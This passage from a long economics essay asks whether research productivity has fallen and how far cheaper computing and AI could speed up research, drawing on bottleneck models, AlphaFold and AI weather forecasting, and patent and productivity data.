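Oil exploration comes closest to a direct measurement of computing helping while problems grew harder, because finding oil gets harder as companies drill the easy sites. Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year with constant computing. BP's computing grew by 70% a year, which would have won back about ten of those points. By these estimates, computing helped substantially, but depletion more than offset the gain. The exact numbers are uncertain, though. A success rate cannot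 fall by 14 points a year for long, and the estimate covers only BP, because the researchers had too little data for ExxonMobil and Total and did not trust Chevron's.

### When the method changed

The five-field study ends around 2021, and its trends describe what people got from computing with the methods they had. Chess is a reason not to treat those trends as fixed. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 desktop processor would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion. A few years later, IBM needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to beat him. Old programs also play much better on new hardware, so better methods and faster machines both improved computer chess.

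The evidence from protein structure prediction is harder to interpret. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that came close to laboratory accuracy in 2020, used far more computing than its rivals. Thompson told Zewe that growth in computing predicts the AlphaFold results well. The fitted line puts a system with that much computing at about 89 points, close to the 92 that the study reports at the top of its range. But a search of about 200 papers yielded computing figures for only five systems, including AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 is the most extreme of those five points, so its own result helped determine the line that appears to predict it.

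In a second test, the group behind Rosetta@home, a project that predicts protein structures on volunteers' computers, kept its method the same but used more computing to try more candidate shapes for each protein. On the hardest proteins, each tenfold increase in computing raised the score by 0.3 points on the 100-point scale according to the paper's table of results, but by about three points according to its text. Even the larger gain is less than half the 6.7 points per tenfold increase across the five systems, which differed in method as well as in computing. More computing with an unchanged method therefore accounts for only part of the progress, and perhaps a very small part.

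Since then researchers have moved beyond the shapes of single proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The old score is close to its ceiling and measures little of this later progress, so researchers cannot simply extend the trend that Thompson and his co-authors fitted.

For decades, weather forecasters improved their predictions by solving the equations of the atmosphere on finer grids. AI models learn instead from records of past weather. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced one of Google DeepMind's early models, explains that more computing makes traditional forecasts more accurate, but the traditional method cannot learn directly from those records.

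The latest model forecasts tropical cyclones. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts of a storm's path, strength and wind pattern are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would have taken about ten years at the pace of the past two decades. At the rate NOAA's computing grew, ten years would have brought roughly 60 times as much computing power. WeatherNext makes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip. Its grid boxes are 28 km across, which Google DeepMind describes as 100 times coarser than those in traditional models. Forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength depended mainly on using a fine grid, and nobody yet fully understands why the coarse one works so well.

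NOAA's AI model also uses far less computing than the agency's physics model, needing only 0.3% as much for a 16-day global forecast, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). It predicts the paths of tropical storms better than the physics model but their strength worse. CBS News adds that the 0.3% figure leaves out training. Training can also take little computing. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) matched GraphCast's accuracy with a model they trained in about six hours on 32 chips. They estimate that GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips of a similar generation.

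On these figures, changing the method brought much larger gains than adding computing to the old one had, which is a problem for both readings. A forecaster in 2015 could have concluded that the remaining problems were intrinsically hard, since each doubling of resolution took eight times the computing, or that computing had little more to add. Either conclusion would have reflected the limits of the existing method as much as the difficulty of predicting the weather.

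The new method still depends on the old one. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center notes that physics-based models produced the baseline used to train the AI models. Decades of observations and expensive calculation went into that baseline. Part of the apparently sudden gain from a better method is therefore a delayed benefit of earlier computing.

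### Inputs that did not grow

Someone who thinks bottlenecks slow research can accept nearly all of this evidence and still object to the conclusion. If computing grows a trillion-fold while other inputs stay nearly the same, its returns will diminish because those inputs are scarce. Thompson and colleagues say that labour and other equipment changed relatively little in the fields they studied. NOAA, for example, had nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 and 11,000 in 2015. A shortage of people, measurements or experiments could therefore look like a problem getting harder.

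In one example, Subramanian and colleagues trained AI weather models of many sizes with different amounts of computing and found that performance improved in a regular pattern. They then trained two models with 5 and 37.5 times as much computing as the largest budget in that pattern, and both performed worse than the pattern predicted. The archive they used holds about 350,000 hourly snapshots of the atmosphere, and the model with the most computing went through the training portion about 14 times. The researchers think the most likely cause is that the models had begun to fit the particular weather in the archive too closely. More computing cannot supply many more independent examples of real weather, which accumulate only as time passes.

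AlphaFold also depended on existing data. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, which computing alone could not have supplied. The success of both methods shows how valuable an archive can be, and the theorist would add that someone had to collect it first.

However, a lack of observations may not have been the main constraint on weather forecasting before AI. Källén and Magnusson (2013), in *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system*, examined what caused thirty years of improvement in forecasts at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. To isolate the effect of observations, they used a set of past forecasts in which only the number of observations had changed. Better models contributed most, better estimates of the atmosphere's starting state contributed a lot around 2000, and additional observations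 contributed less. The comparison covers only the satellite era and the middle of the atmosphere outside the tropics.

People are another possible constraint. Brown told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next, so specialists must decide which to trust and how to blend them. He says specialists are becoming more important, because an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. But *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but specialists can do more with a model that starts closer to the right answer.

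Even within weather forecasting, it is hard to tell which input is holding back the result. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used hindsight to search for starting conditions that would have made GraphCast's forecasts as accurate as possible. Changing only the starting conditions cut the error at ten days by 86%. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, so much of the adjustment must have compensated for errors in GraphCast itself. The 86% reduction therefore doesn't prove that forecasters mainly need better measurements of the atmosphere.

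Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted the model instead of the starting conditions. Over ten days, this reduced GraphCast's forecast loss, a combined measure of error, by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting only the starting conditions and 80% from adjusting both. The forecasts could not show whether the starting conditions or the model had caused the errors, much as growth data cannot show whether harder problems or missing inputs held research back.

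In a further experiment, the researchers made some progress by accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved forecasts from a second model, Pangu-Weather. These changes reduced error by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 79% and 14% without this test. The two models may still share mistakes, so their agreement is not proof. Economists need a similar second source of evidence about research, and one candidate is the share of spending that goes to computing as its price falls.

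## The case that cheap calculation says little about cheap reasoning

Bottlenecks and harder problems are rival explanations for the fall in research productivity, but both rest on fifty years of cheaper computing as evidence of how research responds when one of its inputs becomes abundant. The input that became abundant was calculation. Computers did more arithmetic, ran more simulations and searched more records, while people still chose the questions and interpreted the answers. If reasoning was the scarce input throughout, those fifty years show how little research gains from more calculation when it already has plenty, and they are a poor guide to what would happen if reasoning became abundant too.

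Charles Jones uses his remark about matrices to explain why growth stayed near 2%, but it fits this view equally well. If the person who picks the matrix is the bottleneck, a machine that picked well would help research far more than a faster way of inverting it. Jones accepts this in principle. He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

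### More arithmetic or more workers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, makes the fullest case in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He argues that when a country's workforce doubles, its output at least doubles once it has built the extra buildings and machines, because the new workers can do every kind of job. He contrasts this with computing, where doubling the amount has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%.

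Shulman's explanation starts with human computers, people who did arithmetic by hand for a living. Machines can now do the work of millions of them for almost nothing. The world uses billions of times as much arithmetic as it did then, but nobody would pay billions of times those workers' wages for it, because the other things needed to make arithmetic useful have not grown as much. Shulman expects the fraction to rise from a fifth to one or more as computers learn to do more kinds of work. The figure of a fifth is a rough estimate he gave in a conversation, and it measures what buyers pay rather than how much the arithmetic adds to research.

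Until recently, the world had very little computing power compared with human brains. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 more recently. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a single human brain. On these figures, all the computers on Earth combined had less computing power in 1980 than one person, so even a perfect method of turning computation into reasoning would have had almost no effect that an economist could detect at the time.

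Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. Shulman thinks one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000, comes close to matching a brain. His estimate is below the bottom of Restrepo's range, but even by that estimate, the total for 1980 would be only about one brain.

### Better machines and wider automation

The model that Benjamin Jones built for research budgets separates two kinds of progress that the phrase "better computers" runs together. Machines can improve at the tasks they already do, or they can take over tasks from people. When machines improve without limit and people keep a fraction ρ of the research tasks they do now, the most that progress can speed up is:

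largest progress multiple = [ρ·(1 − s)]^(−1/(1 − σ))

As before, s is the share of the budget that goes to machines at the start. If s is a third, σ is 0.5 and there is no new automation, so that ρ is 1, the formula gives the ceiling of 2.25 from Jones's earlier example. He finds that the ceiling rises to 4 if machines also take over 25% of the human tasks, and to 225 if they take over 90%.

The 4 is the product of two doublings. People's work took two-thirds of the budget, so after machines take over a quarter of that work, the remaining human tasks cost half the old budget. Because machine work is free, the laboratory can spend the whole budget on those tasks and put twice as much human effort into each. The second doubling comes from the unlimited supply of everything else. If machines take over 90% of people's work, the remaining tasks cost a fifteenth of the old budget, so both factors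 rise from 2 to 15, and their product is 225.

Applying the formula to other elasticities gives the following ceilings.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 90% | 48 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

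If we read the history of computing as evidence for an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, we should expect little from making machines perfect at the tasks they already do. But the same elasticity implies that progress could speed up as much as 48-fold if those machines also took over nine-tenths of what researchers do. A low elasticity is therefore a weak argument against large gains from cheap reasoning. It limits what any one set of tasks can contribute, but it also makes automating the bottleneck tasks more valuable.

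These are upper limits, and the gains from machines of finite ability are much smaller. If machines do half of all research tasks at the start, then take on 90% of the tasks humans were doing and become ten times more productive, the full version of the formula gives about a 14-fold speed-up.

Automation also does little to speed up research if the machines aren't very productive. In Benjamin Jones's example, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold if machines took over every human task but were on average no better than they are now. It would not speed up at all if the machines did the work no more cheaply than people. To speed up research ten-fold with σ at 0.5, machines must take over more than half of the human tasks, however productive they are. If they take over 60%, they must also become about 100 times more productive, while if they take over 80%, about ten times is enough.

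### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI research, where better AI can help build the next version. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much research AI gets out of a unit of computation on those tasks. If an AI that already writes code starts writing better code for the same money, its efficiency has risen but its capability has not.

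Many models of AI progress add up all research in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, so he divides research into complementary tasks, some of which AI cannot do at all.

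He then holds the number of chips and of human researchers fixed and finds that AI progress would keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improved fast enough. If only efficiency improved, AI would do more and more of the same tasks, but the number of researchers would still limit the rest. If only capability improved, the same chips would be spread over more and more tasks, so each task would get less computation.

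Past computing resembles the case where only efficiency improves, because computers became enormously more efficient at some tasks but spread more slowly to new ones. In Tadepalli's model, as in Nordhaus's, the tasks left to humans eventually limit progress under that pattern. But we can't infer from this what happens when capability grows too.

To see whether both are growing fast enough, he divides the growth rate of each by that of research effort. A ratio above one means that the quantity more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles. For efficiency, the computation needed for a given result has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 0.92 to 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

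Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of lengths among METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger computers, he gets 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

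Both values exceed one in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, as it is in 80% of the simulations. If so, AI that can do most of a researcher's tasks will not cause an explosion unless its work also keeps getting cheaper.

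Taken literally, the capability estimate's doubling every 131 days would automate more than 90% of the remaining human work every year. This estimate in particular seems too high, perhaps because METR's tasks are better defined than most research tasks of the same length. Tadepalli also counts only the computation used to run AI workers, not the computation used for experiments, which is central to the dispute over AI laboratories.

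### Turning computation into reasoning

A conventional program follows steps that somebody wrote down, so its programmers must first understand the task well enough to describe it. Extra computing power lets it run those steps faster or on more data. A learned model acquires its procedure from examples, and more computation can give it abilities that no programmer knew how to code. Shulman thinks AI research has recently become easier partly because more methods work once there is enough computation to run them.

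Restrepo measures each type of work by the amount of computation needed to replace one unit of human effort. For work that computers cannot do, that amount is infinite, so a fall in the price of computing makes no difference. Once somebody discovers how to do the work with a finite amount of computation, every later fall in price makes the machine cheaper relative to the person. A million-fold fall in price before the discovery can therefore matter less than a ten-fold fall after it.

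He uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for the knowledge of how to turn computation into all types of useful work. Before AGI, computing and labour might combine as in the σ = 1 case, where each multiplies the effect of the other. If computing has a weight of 0.05, doubling it raises output by about 3.5%. With AGI and enough computation, output becomes a sum. In the simplest case, where all workers have the same skills, the formula is:

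Y = A·(Q + c·L)

Q is the amount of computation, L is the number of workers, c is the computation needed to replace one worker, and A is the output from each unit of computation. If computers already supply 90% of the total in brackets, doubling Q raises output by 90%, about 25 times the effect the same doubling had before, even though the chips haven't changed.

In the economy Restrepo describes, output eventually grows as fast as computation. Machines take over all "bottleneck" work, which is the work that growth requires, but people may keep some "accessory" work, such as crafts or live performance. When AI also does the science, the growth of computation determines the pace of discovery. That can sustain steady exponential progress even with a shrinking population, but it doesn't produce an infinite explosion.

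All of this follows from Restrepo's assumption, which he does not try to prove, that every kind of work will be possible with a finite amount of computation. He includes physical work by treating Q as a bundle of computation, energy and the machines it controls. His sum does not apply as long as even one bottleneck task cannot be done with any finite amount of computation. His paper shows that past returns to computing need not predict future ones, but whether they will differ depends on how much of research AI can do.

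### Two replies to Jones and Tonetti

Jones and Tonetti disagree with two of their critics on that question. Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about their model, whose parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He thinks the model is a very reasonable way to measure past automation, but he objects to applying its parameters to the future, because the last three to five years may have brought information that forty years of data do not contain.

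Coey gives the rule for producing ideas as an example. One of its parameters describes how much existing ideas help researchers find new ones, and another describes how much additional research effort adds. AI might raise the first by finding and recombining earlier work, and the second by helping scientists decide where to look. Both would then differ from the values that economists infer from a past in which only people did these things. Coey doesn't estimate how large either change would be, and he concedes that critics of a model need to offer a better one.

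He also suggests adding digital workers as a third way to do any task, alongside people and ordinary machines, with a stock that grows through its own investment. This would change Jones and Tonetti's model less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task, so a digital worker could enter the equations as a more productive machine. The speed would differ, because companies can copy software much faster than they can train people.

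Bayesian Investor dates the break in the trend to about a decade ago, when AI moved from systems that learned one task to systems whose learning carries over to others. The data Jones and Tonetti use end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor takes METR's time horizons as a sign of the new trend, expects it to extend to physical work, and predicts that after 2030 the remaining weak links will mostly be inputs such as energy, not human labour.

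Jones and Tonetti allow for a break with the past in a simulation where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. But they take that speed from the industry's history, which is mostly about cheaper calculation. The critics are right that such data cannot rule out faster automation, but they say less about how much faster it will be. A long time horizon on software tasks is stronger evidence about work done at a screen than about nursing or wiring a house.

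### Calculation was once skilled work

The best argument against this view also draws on the history of human computers. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that true AGI would differ from earlier inventions because it would be "labor itself", as if billions of extra people had arrived. Karpathy answered that computing was labour too, and that growth stayed on its old path when computers took over information processing that had been people's jobs. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in the growth figures and could not find it, and he expected growth to stay on the same 2% trend with AI.

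Multiplying long numbers quickly and without mistakes is mental work, and it looks like mere calculation partly because machines do it so well. People may come to see proving theorems or choosing statistical methods the same way. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones said that any task can hold research back until machines do it very well, and that the tasks around it then become the limit.

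He pointed again to statistical software, which took over a large share of economists' work without, as far as he can see, any sharp change in the pace of progress in economics. He also said that computing had become 10^17 times more productive in five decades, while total factor productivity roughly tripled. Nordhaus's long-run rate implies a gain closer to 10^11 or 10^12, but the argument works equally well with the smaller number.

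Reasoning, too, is made up of several tasks. In an interview with the economist Huiyu Li, Benjamin Jones said that producing an economics paper involves finding a question, matching it to data and a method, noticing that a measurement is flawed, building a theory, challenging one's own results and writing them up. AI could do several of these well and leave the rest to people. Li said that AI now checks her papers and code for consistency, and that in many cases she is the bottleneck.

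Checking may be one of the tasks that remain. Benjamin Jones points out that 98% is a very good score on a test, but an error in the other 2% can ruin a rocket or a research project. Karpathy mentions radiology, where AI became very good at recognising what is in an image. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that radiologists would disappear, but they did not. Their job also involves patients and many other messy duties.

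The replacement of human computers is good evidence that automating one kind of mental work need not speed up research much, but it is weaker evidence about automating most kinds. Human computers did arithmetic, and the scientists who used their results went on doing nearly all the other work. In the table, replacing human computers moved research a little way down from the top row. When machines take over 90% of human tasks, the bottleneck moves again, but the limit on the speedup is far higher. Karpathy's forecast therefore rests less on the history of human computers than on his expectation that AI will do some things, fail at others and spread gradually. Patel replied that growth has changed pace before, rising from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution.

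### Laboratories, trials and aircraft

Even if AI took over all the reasoning, researchers would still need experiments. Benjamin Jones expects the effect to differ greatly between fields. A superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but might speed it up only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists knew before. Researchers can use these proposals to decide where to look, but someone still has to find out whether a given material is useful.

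His ceiling of 225 leaves this problem out because he assumes that every other machine becomes infinitely productive along with AI. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, as in his earlier case, equipment and materials that it cannot improve still take a sixth of the original budget. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling for 90% automation then drops from 225 to about 18, and the ceiling for 25% drops from 4 to 2.25. Even if AI did every human task perfectly, progress could rise at most 36-fold.

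Karthik Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) makes a similar argument with Amdahl's law. He guesses that AI could address about 90% of what slows pure mathematics, allowing a ten-fold speed-up, and about 30% of what slows commercial aviation, allowing about 1.4-fold. Aircraft makers must still build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests, satisfy regulators and replace expensive fleets. AI has since begun to resolve famous open problems in mathematics, which fits his view of the field.

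If the same percentages were shares of a research budget, Benjamin Jones's formula with σ at 0.5 would give gains of 100-fold for mathematics and about two-fold for aviation. These differ from the Amdahl's law results because Jones's model assumes a laboratory spends its savings on the remaining tasks, while Amdahl's law treats the time for those tasks as fixed. Jones's model suits work that more money can speed up, such as experiments that can run side by side, but Amdahl's law is a better guide to a trial that must follow patients for five years.

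Better reasoning could ease some physical limits on research. Duraisamy expects robotic laboratories and detailed simulations to shorten some of the delays, and researchers could need fewer experiments if they chose them better. Coey expects strong incentives to direct innovation at whichever tasks hold production back. But some reasoning may stay expensive, because AI learns most easily where someone can check the answer with little effort. In turbulence research, Duraisamy's field, researchers do not always agree on what would count as progress.

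Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. Even if mathematics and software advanced very quickly, slow progress in construction and medicine could still limit economic growth. He thinks health works the same way, since curing cancer would still leave heart disease, stroke and dementia to limit how long people live.

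## Has research productivity fallen once computers are counted as an input?

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, and their finding that research productivity has fallen depends partly on this measure. Economists who count the inputs or the ideas differently have found a smaller fall, or none.

### What dividing by wages leaves out

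Matt Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD. Suppose an industry's research spending rises from $20 million in 1950 to $80 million in 2000, after inflation, while a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 to $80,000. The effective number of researchers, which is spending divided by salary, is 1,000 in both years. If half the money pays for scientists, the industry employs 500 in both years, but its spending on equipment and materials grows from $10 million to $40 million. Each scientist in 2000 has four times as much to work with, although measured effort has not changed.

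Bloom and colleagues intended this. They argue that a constant effective number of researchers cannot keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate, even when a richer economy equips them better.

The example assumes that equipment prices rise with inflation. If part of the $40 million buys computers, the real increase is far larger. If computation were counted directly, inputs would grow faster and, for the same output, productivity would fall further, so dividing by wages understates the fall.

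How much counting computers enlarges the fall depends on computing's share of the budget and on σ. With the same illustrative 5% share and 100 million-fold gain, the eight-fold fall in US research productivity becomes about nine-fold if σ is 0.5 and 20-fold if it is 1. These figures match the earlier estimates of how much harder problems must have become, because removing the computers' help from measured productivity leaves only the difficulty. Correcting for computers therefore requires an assumption about how well they replace researchers.

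Official statistics have the same problem. Statisticians often adjust research spending for inflation with an index of input prices, but *Deflating Intangible Investment* (2021) points to products used in innovation whose prices fell dramatically, a drop that existing indexes did not capture.

### Research capital beside researchers

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added capital to the formula. Their version is a CES function of research capital K and research labour R:

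new ideas = [a·(E_K·K)^ρ + (1 − a)·(E_R·R)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E_K and E_R measure how productive a unit of each input is, and both can change over time. The paper measures new ideas by US patent applications from 1968 to 2019, and labour by hours worked in scientific, engineering, computing and related occupations. It estimates σ from this formula and a second equation, which relates spending on capital and labour to the effective quantities of each.

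Their preferred estimates of σ are 0.76 and 0.79, and checks with other measures of capital and labour gave 0.64 to 0.84. These values imply that the inputs are complements, but weaker ones than the σ of 0.5 that Benjamin Jones favours would imply. In his example of a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the ceiling from 2.25-fold to 7.6-fold.

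Growiec and colleagues also found no lasting fall in productivity. The productivity of research labour rose 1.1% a year, while that of research capital moved in a long wave. Their combined productivity fluctuated around a constant average, falling until the 1980s, rising until about 2010 and then starting to fall again. They conclude that the US has been short of research capital, and that this shortage can look like ideas getting harder to find.

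However, much of the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues comes from how each group counts ideas. The table gives average changes that Growiec and colleagues report before they include capital.

| Measure of research productivity | Average change per year, 1968–2019 |
|---|---|
| New patent applications per researcher | +1.1% |
| New patent applications per effective researcher | +0.7% |
| New applications relative to patents in force, per researcher | −1.3% |
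| New applications relative to patents in force, per effective researcher | −1.6% |

The first two rows count new ideas, and the last two count proportional growth in the stock of ideas, which is closer to what Bloom and colleagues measure. The number of new ideas can stay steady while proportional growth slows, as with Clancy's cook.

When Growiec and colleagues replaced patents with TFP growth as the measure of output, they estimated σ at about 0.6 and found that the productivity of research labour fell 2.5% a year. I would give this result little weight as independent support for Bloom and colleagues. They used one plus the growth rate as output to avoid taking logarithms of negative numbers, so 2% growth counts as 1.02 and 1% growth as 1.01. Output measured this way barely changes, so when inputs rise 2% to 3% a year, estimated productivity has to fall at about the same rate.

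Their capital series also measures computing poorly. They describe research capital as things like computing facilities and giant telescopes, but they built the series from official figures for investment in research and development (R&D). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis treats all R&D spending as investment and values it at cost, including researchers' pay. The series is therefore a stock of all past R&D spending, depreciated at 15% a year, and researchers' pay enters the formula twice, as labour and as capital.

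The series grew 3.4% a year, while the computation a dollar buys grew roughly 45% to 70% a year. The estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 mostly reflects how current researchers combine with the results of earlier research, and is only weak evidence of how they combine with cheap computation.

Computers may still have raised the productivity of capital somewhat. It rose most between the 1980s and the 2000s, as laboratories adopted information technology. But patenting surged in the same years, and firms may simply have become more willing to patent their inventions.

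### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links patents to 1977–2021 Census Bureau records of US private firms with employees. Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from growth, but this much more detailed evidence makes it possible to study separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

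Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their starting level over the period. The ratio fell among firms listed on the stock market, which Bloom and colleagues used for their evidence on US companies. Listed firms' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30%, so studies of those groups miss a growing part of US invention. The 1.5-fold figure is also incomplete, because it covers only firms in the government's R&D surveys, which account for about 60% of patents.

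Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices instead of wages. Wages rose faster, so this choice makes measured research inputs grow faster and a rise in productivity harder to find. But it doesn't account for the falling price of computing. Suppose these firms spent a constant 5% of their research budgets on computing, and computing became 20% cheaper each year, about the rate in government price indexes for whole computers. Counting the extra computing would then multiply the growth in inputs over 35 years by about 1.5 and cancel the entire gain in patents per unit of input. If the price of computing fell as fast as the price of raw calculation, patents per unit of input would have dropped by about a fifth. If computing were only 1% of budgets, most of the gain would remain.

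The researchers also estimated how many more patents a firm gets when it spends more on research. In the late 1970s, 10% more spending went with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s it went with nearly 5% more. Returns still diminish within each firm, but less steeply than before. The link may not be causal, because a promising new product could lead a firm both to spend more and to patent more.

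A further test was whether patenting had generally declined after allowing for each firm's research inputs. Only two of the 18 combinations of firms, patent measures and input measures showed a statistically clear decline. One of those two, though, uses the most straightforward pair of measures, patents granted and research spending.

Patents also remained a good predictor of growth. When a firm's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster at the start of the study period and 3.7 points faster at the end. The part of growth unrelated to firms' own patents rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Among patenting firms, forces other than patents and employment added eight points to sales growth between 2002 and 2007, but subtracted three between 2007 and 2012 and one between 2012 and 2017.

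These findings suggest that much of the puzzle lies in how research results are used rather than in research itself. An essay in Asterisk gives a hypothetical example in which plant breeders keep producing better seed varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or think they're risky. Yields would stagnate, and an economist who looked only at yields would conclude that breeding had become less productive.

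*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, suggests several reasons why the use of ideas could have slowed. Innovations may spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth may mean fewer start-ups, and large firms may use political connections to hold off competitors. The think tank infers that a large increase in new ideas from AI would not automatically bring a productivity boom.

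### How much of the fall happens in research

Figures from Growiec and colleagues give a rough estimate of where the decline in research productivity occurs. The proportional growth of the patent stock per effective researcher fell 1.6% a year, which nearly halves it over four decades. Research productivity measured with TFP fell eight-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s, or about 5% a year. If a patent now represents as much new knowledge as it used to, only about a third of the annual decline occurs between research and patents, and the rest occurs between patents and productivity.

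The title of Fort and colleagues' study therefore suggests a sharper conflict with Bloom and colleagues than the data show. Research spending in their panel roughly tripled, yet the sales growth they could attribute to patents stayed between one and four percentage points in every five-year period. They explain that their estimates predict more patents from more research, but not necessarily faster growth in the stock of patents.

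The division also misses the many inventions that firms keep secret, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. Patents also differ greatly in value, so the researchers counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell back, but ended above their starting level. That makes a simple decline in quality less likely, though the measure stops in 2011 because it compares each patent with several years of later ones.

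According to Asterisk, an earlier version of the study found that the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen. The essay takes this as a sign that markets reward good technology less than before. But investors would also pay less for patents if the ideas in them had become less useful. The decline in growth unrelated to a firm's own patents is just as ambiguous. That growth includes what firms gain from one another's ideas, so it would fall if ideas became weaker or if they spread more slowly.

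Economists also disagree about whether markets have become worse at favouring productive firms. Asterisk cites work by Decker and colleagues, who found that individual firms improved as fast as before but less productive ones gained market share. Growiec and colleagues cite Baqaee and Farhi, who found that a better allocation of resources produced about half of US TFP growth from 1997 to 2015. If Baqaee and Farhi are right, new technology contributed even less to growth in those years, both in total and per researcher, than the TFP figures suggest.

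### Papers, prizes and disruption

Researchers have also tried to measure science directly rather than through patents or economic growth. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's *Could AI slow science?*, the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed by the measures they review. The finding about progress depends largely on how those measures define it.

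One of the best-known measures is an index of disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that the paper replaced that work. The table lists this and other measures from Narayanan and Kapoor and from Clancy's OECD review, with the main objection to each.

| Measure | Trend | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per author | Steady through the twentieth century, slightly higher since | Papers differ greatly in how much they add |
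| Disruption index | The typical paper has become less disruptive | Citation habits have changed, and AlphaFold scores as not disruptive |
| Share of Nobel Prizes for work published in the previous 20 years | Down from nearly 90% before the 1970s to about 50% | Recognition may simply take longer |
| Scientists' comparisons of Nobel-winning discoveries | No clear preference for more recent decades | A few famous discoveries may not represent science as a whole |
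| Distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles | Up from 1900 to about 2005, then down | A narrower range of topics need not mean slower progress |
| Exceptional scientists per head of population | Up until about 1950, then down | Recognition takes time, and teams now do more of the work |

Changes in how scientists give credit could lower both the disruption index and the share of recent Nobel-winning work. The comparisons of Nobel-winning discoveries are harder to dismiss on these grounds, but they suggest that the best discoveries have stayed about equally important. That is a slowdown only relative to the enormous increase in scientists and funding. None of these measures adjusts for the computers that scientists use.

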